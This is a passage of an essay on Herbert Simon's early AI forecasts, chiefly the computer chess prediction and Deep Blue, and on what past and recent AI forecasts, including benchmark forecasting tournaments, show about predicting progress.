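The mailing-list post lists two later candidates. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They devised the proof themselves and used the machine to check many cases. In 1996 a program found a proof for the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. This is much closer to what Simon described, though people had posed the question, and the proof came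 only seven months before Kasparov lost. By the end of 2026 computers could prove important new theorems. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) that a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved one case of the conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s.

The forecast about psychology is harder to check. Simon had said that most theories would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs, and the second category could include a great deal. In 1994 he conceded that people could argue about "most", but pointed out that the General Problem Solver and a number of other programs were widely accepted. That does not show that most theories in psychology took this form. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how Simon's colleagues at first resisted the idea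 of the mind as a computer and were slow to accept it, which suggests that 1967 was too early. The idea did become very influential, but Gobet says that in his last years Simon was disappointed to see this kind of psychology losing ground to neural networks and then to brain science.

None of the three forecasts clearly came true by 1967 as Simon had worded it. The chess forecast failed most visibly because it was the easiest to check.

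### Speed or knowledge

Simon had favoured selective search, but Deep Blue examined more positions in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Gobet, who met Simon almost weekly from 1990 to 1995, says Simon was pleased that a computer had won in 1997 but disappointed that it had done so essentially by brute force.

In print, Simon argued differently. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two separate essays explaining the win. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commented on the match, attributed it to "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata attributed most of the machine's improvement since 1996 to chess knowledge.

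Their argument starts from Deep Blue's branching factor, which they estimate at four or five after alpha-beta and other savings. If each extra ply multiplies the work by b, a machine that runs twice as fast can search deeper by

log 2 / log b

plies. That is 0.5 of a ply when b is 4 and 0.43 when b is 5. IBM had roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed between the matches, so speed alone had added less than one move by one side. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched all said that the machine played differently, and that it adapted better to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that the difference must come mainly from what it knew about chess.

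Elo's formula gives a rough check. A player who scores two points out of six against Kasparov performs about 120 rating points below him, and one who scores 3½ performs about 60 points above him. Deep Blue therefore gained about 180 points in fifteen months, or 120 if the second game of the rematch counts as a draw. Between Mac Hack and Deep Thought, greater speed added about six plies of search, and the rating rose by about 1,060 points. Even if speed caused the whole rise, each ply added less than 180 points, and half a ply less than 90.

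That leaves at least 30 to 90 points unexplained, and knowledge is the obvious candidate. But six games are too few to measure such a gain, and Kasparov's state of mind may account for some of it. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he already looked beaten after the fourth game, though the score was level.

Campbell's account partly supports Simon and Munakata. He lists both the doubled speed and the added patterns as reasons for the improvement, without saying which mattered more. Simon and Munakata guessed some of the details, because IBM had said little about the machine's chess knowledge. They supposed, for example, that its opening book held tens of thousands of game trees, far more than the 4,000 positions in the handmade library.

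Even if they were right about that year, their argument does not explain how Deep Blue had come close to Kasparov's level. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which had lost to him twice in 1989. With their own branching factor, that speedup adds between three and a half and four plies of search depth. Deep Blue already had most of that speed in 1996, when it took two points from Kasparov with less chess knowledge than it later had.

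Deep Blue also used its knowledge differently from a person. In Simon's theory, a master recognises a pattern that brings a few good moves to mind, so there is little left to search. Deep Blue mostly used patterns to score positions reached by searching. Simon and Munakata put a human player's limit at about 1,000 branches a move and Deep Blue's search at 18 billion positions in three minutes, 18 million times as many. They acknowledged that its strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". They hoped that its extra speed might go into recognising patterns and so make the search more selective. Deep Blue did follow a few lines very deeply, but it still searched on a scale that no person could.

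The most admired move of the match came in the second game, when Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov saw in this "a very human sense of danger" and said that only the best players in the world could have found it. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the machine was about to move its queen when a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. Its score for the queen move fell, and it spent about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, finding a better move. Later in the same game, its search did not find the move that would have let Kasparov draw, because the draw lay a few plies too deep.

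Simon had some success with selective search. In the 1960s he and his student George Baylor wrote MATER, a program that looked only for checkmating combinations. Simon told Omni that it found most of the brilliant combinations in the chess books, some about eight moves deep, without examining more than 100 choices. But it worked on positions where a forced win was likely, and it searched mainly for forcing moves such as checks. MATER did not try to choose sensible moves in quiet positions, which is a much harder problem for a selective program.

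Berliner thought that a program could not play in the human style until it could learn its patterns for itself, because there were too many for a programmer to adjust by hand. Writing after Simon's death, he doubted that anyone would try to build such a program now that brute force had succeeded. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built something close to one, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. AlphaZero supports Simon's views on selective search better than anything in Deep Blue does, although it still examined tens of thousands of positions a second.

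## What the miss shows about forecasting AI

Simon based his ten-year forecast on his impression of how fast research was moving. Once chess programs had played enough rated opponents, later forecasters could plot the programs' ratings against time or computer speed and extend the line to the champion's level.

After Deep Blue's win, Levy (1997), in a study subtitled *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been almost right, and by what margin. He compared these guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions programs examined per second and one from their yearly gain in playing strength. He asked whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, and cautiously concluded that it belonged in the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

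### Extending the ratings

Two ratings are enough to try the yearly method. Mac Hack was rated about 1500 in late 1967, and Chess 4.7, the program Levy beat to win his bet, was rated about 2030 in 1978. That is a gain of 530 points in 11 years, or about 48 a year. At that rate, programs would take 27 years to gain the 1,300 points between Mac Hack and a champion's 2800. They would reach it in 1994, three years before Deep Blue won.

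Later ratings fit the line well. The line is at about 2590 in the summer of 1990, when Deep Thought's rating was 2552. In *ROBOT* (1998), Moravec plots a similar climb from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or 46 points a year. His 1956 figure must be an estimate, since no program had a rating then.

The date is uncertain, partly because sources differ on how strong the programs were in the late 1970s. The HiTech team put Chess 4.6 at only about 1900 in those years, while *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) says the Northwestern program passed 2000 in 1979. The line reaches 2800 in about 1998 if it passes through 2000 in 1979, and in 2003 if it passes through 1900 in 1978. The programs also had American ratings, while 2800 is a champion's rating on the international scale. Using Hsu's estimate of Kasparov's American rating, about 2850, adds another year.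 A careful forecaster in 1978 would have given a range, roughly from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s.

The forecast also depends on which two ratings the line is drawn through. The early Northwestern versions were rated about 1600 in the early 1970s, so someone who drew the line in 1972 would have found a gain of about 25 points a year and predicted a computer champion around 2020. Nothing in those ratings showed that the programmers were about to switch to brute force and get a much faster computer.

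In 1957 Simon had no data on how well programs played full chess because, according to Hsu and colleagues, no program could follow all the rules until 1958. He could still have given a wide range of dates.

### What speed was worth

The ratings rose steadily because computers kept getting faster by large multiples. Each extra ply takes about six times the work, and Hsu and colleagues report that in the 1970s each ply added about 200 rating points. In 1990 they used this relation to forecast the strength of the machine they were designing at IBM. It was to be 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, which allows

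log 1,000 / log 6 = 3.9

extra plies, or about 770 points. They projected a rating of 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. By Elo's formula, Kasparov could then expect about a third of a point from six games. They thought the machine might beat him as soon as 1992.

Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. By the same rule, that speedup should have added 3.1 plies and 620 points, raising the rating from about 2600 to 3220. Deep Blue's score in the 1997 match corresponds to a rating of about 2880. The gain was therefore about 280 points for eight doublings of speed, or 35 points per doubling instead of the 77 expected under the rule.

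Six games give only a rough figure, and the rating scales differ. But Deep Blue also had more chess knowledge than Deep Thought, so speed probably accounted for even less of the gain. Others had already lowered their estimates of how much doubling a machine's speed adds to its rating. Robinson (1995) puts it at about 40 points for machines rated above 2500, and *the new chess world champion* (2014) says the usual estimate fell from 50 points to about 30 over ten years. Hsu's team had extended a rule from weaker programs to a level where nobody had tested it.

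### The experts' guesses

Levy (1986) took up the question in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, eleven years before the match. That year he also extrapolated from a graph of program ratings for 1967 to 1985 and got an answer of 1994. In 1989 he and Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised computer chess tournaments, collected estimates from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an exchange in an internet chess group, gives some of those estimates.

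| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean of the poll, without "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Robert Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

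By Whitley's reading, the median answer was about 2000, so the group did fairly well. Hsu's accuracy is a special case because he was building the machine.

Levy's two forecasts are the most instructive. The one from his graph was off by three years. The one he gave as his own opinion three years later was off by 17, evidently because he didn't trust the graph.

Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, became less accurate in his forecasts as he learned more. He explained in 1993 that he had spent a couple of years working on how a program should judge a passed pawn that has no neighboring pawns to defend it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and is sometimes lost, and a program could not search far enough ahead to find out which. He concluded that programs would need much better chess knowledge to beat Kasparov. The problem was hard, but Deep Blue won without a general solution to it. People who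 work on a hard problem every day can easily assume that progress depends on solving it.

Trend forecasts could also be too early. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quotes Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, who expected a computer champion within four years. Still, forecasts based on the trend were close. On 10 May 1997, the day before the last game, the computer scientist Traub recalled in *Deep Blue* (1997) that predictions based on the improvement in machine chess had pointed to the late 1990s.

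### The sceptics' errors

In 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book", and he doubted that a program would become even an international master before 2000. In a 1979 interview, reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure*, he was certain that a computer would become champion. He said he had changed his mind in 1974, when a program sacrificed a piece for a lasting positional advantage just after he had told the audience that he would be very surprised if it did. In 1996, however, he told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it, but Kasparov lost the first game.

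The chess historian Winter collects many other predictions in *Chess and Computers*. In 1963 I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected people to keep the title "for centuries to come". The same year, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh predicted on Moscow television that machines would compete with masters and perhaps grandmasters in about 35 years, which was about ten years too long. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could never play better than a man. David Bronstein correctly predicted separate championships for people and machines by 2000.

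Kasparov was the most confident that computers would fall short. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat grandmaster Bent Larsen. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him. After he beat Deep Blue in 1996, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, the consensus was that he would have dominated even more had the match continued.

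Kasparov, Levy and Smyslov knew far more about chess than Simon did, and in 1957 that kind of knowledge would have been enough to reject his date. But it was little help in predicting what faster machines would do later. They could see which parts of the game programs played badly, as Berliner had in the 1950s, but they could not tell from the moves how soon greater speed would make those weaknesses unimportant.

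### Effort and dates

Simon blamed his missed date on extra work on computer chess that never came. If a forecast depends on how much work people will do, the forecaster should say so at the time. There is good evidence that effort mattered in chess. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy says the annual tournaments that began in 1970 were the main reason programs improved so steadily, because the programmers talked during the games and took each other's ideas home. In the 1979 interview he recalled people writing a chess program in secret in 1972 because their university would have accused them of wasting computer time.

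Extrapolation depends just as much on effort, though the graph doesn't show it. Ratings kept rising only because people kept writing programs and paying for faster machines. Hsu's team planned to combine 1,000 chips by 1992, but the machine that won in 1997 had 480.

A forecast's condition has to be precise to be useful. Horowitz and Rothenberg predicted that people would keep the title for centuries unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Deep Blue was one by the standards of 1963, so their forecast technically holds, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about when to expect a computer champion. If Simon had specified a number of research teams or a machine speed, readers in 1967 could have checked whether the condition held.

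Simon was right about the outcome but wrong about the date, and how much credit he deserves depends on what the forecast was for. Simon was a better guide than Smyslov to whether chess was beyond machines, but anyone who used his forecast to plan a research budget for the 1960s would have wasted money. A prediction with no deadline earns this kind of credit too easily, because it can hardly be proved wrong. Bobby Fischer made one in 1968, when he wrote, correctly, that a computer could eventually become champion.

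Giving a range of dates is a better way to be honest about timing. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes two such ranges. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if it came within a century at all. In 1977 John McCarthy gave five to 500 years for the conceptual breakthroughs that AI needed. Good's range was too narrow, but readers could learn from its failure, whereas McCarthy's was too wide for anyone to plan by.

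### Chess as the core of intelligence

Simon's date mattered more because many early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would reveal how intelligence works in general. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere. Newborn recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) that early programmers also thought chess would reveal some of the secrets of how the mind computes.

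People who play chess very well seem to use planning, judgement and memory, but a machine that plays as well would need these only if it had to win in the same way. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, still inferred intelligence from strong play, and thought that a program able to outthink a strong player would bring a fully artificial intellect closer. He had seen the problem in 1979, when he said he would regret a champion that won by brute force and would prefer one that examined a few moves intelligently, because that would be a real advance in AI.

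By the 1990s many researchers had given up on the idea. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), the programme of a conference discussion, lists one speaker on whether computer chess was science or engineering and another, David Wilkins, who was to argue that the board game Go was a better subject. Before the 1997 match Robert Levinson, a computer scientist at UC Santa Cruz, said that IBM had written "a terrific program to play chess, that's all". He said Deep Blue could not explain why it won, or examine its own reasoning and change it.

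Levinson turned out to be right about Deep Blue. Its victory gave no reason to expect a machine that could run a company or write a novel. Anyone who had read Simon's forecast as a prediction of general intelligence would have been badly misled in 1997, even if he had got the date right. But chess does not require a narrow method. AlphaZero later used the same procedure to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A forecaster who wants to treat a chess result as evidence of broader ability has to specify the method as well as the result.

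### How much one miss proves

Muehlhauser traced many old AI predictions to their sources and found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerate it. He was testing the idea that AI researchers are always too optimistic. Writers often cite Simon's forecast as proof of that idea.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's claim, which he traces to 1960, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including some that involved solving problems or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser suggests that Simon therefore may not have meant machines with full human abilities. This reading is probably too generous, because Simon was relying on the economic idea of comparative advantage, which leaves work for people even when machines are better at everything.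 The passage therefore softens his economic forecast more than his technical one.

Muehlhauser's case is stronger for a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

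Simon's optimism was not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Most early papers gave no dates. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups. Early AI scientists made five, futurists who knew each other from the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from interviews that one blogger held in 2011 and 2012. He warns against drawing firm conclusions from such a sample.

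The sample is also biased toward failures, because a bold forecast with a clear deadline is easy to remember when it fails. McCarthy, who had lost his bet with Levy, made a little-known forecast in June 1989 that turned out to be right. He wrote that programs could plausibly beat the world champion within ten years.

If Simon had been 90% sure of each of his four forecasts, and they were independent, the chance of missing all four would have been one in 10,000. That figure is too low, because all four rested on his view of how fast research was moving, but he was still almost certainly overconfident. One man's forecasts from one year can't show how AI forecasters in general tend to err.

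### Recent forecasts

Researchers have scored larger groups of AI forecasts, and many of these, unlike Simon's, underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was also far above what forecasters thought likely. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other subjects, underestimated progress the most, and did so again the next year.

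A larger test began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the answers that 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave to 38 questions. On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

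The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were mostly close on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's. Most respondents found the survey through a newsletter and social media, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

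| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
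| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue. An outdated starting figure caused some of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the fastest growth most forecasters had in mind would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year. On Cybench, by contrast, some forecasters seem to have erred by ignoring the existing trend and reasoning from how hard the test looked, much as Hyatt had reasoned from the passed pawn.

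The 2022 tournament gives the clearest comparison between human judgement and extending trends. Across its 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that it beat the formula. This was partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which such a formula predicts well.

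All these tests cover about one to three years, while Simon was forecasting ten years ahead. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so it is hard to use a good short-term record to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next group of questions from 2022 comes due in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead.
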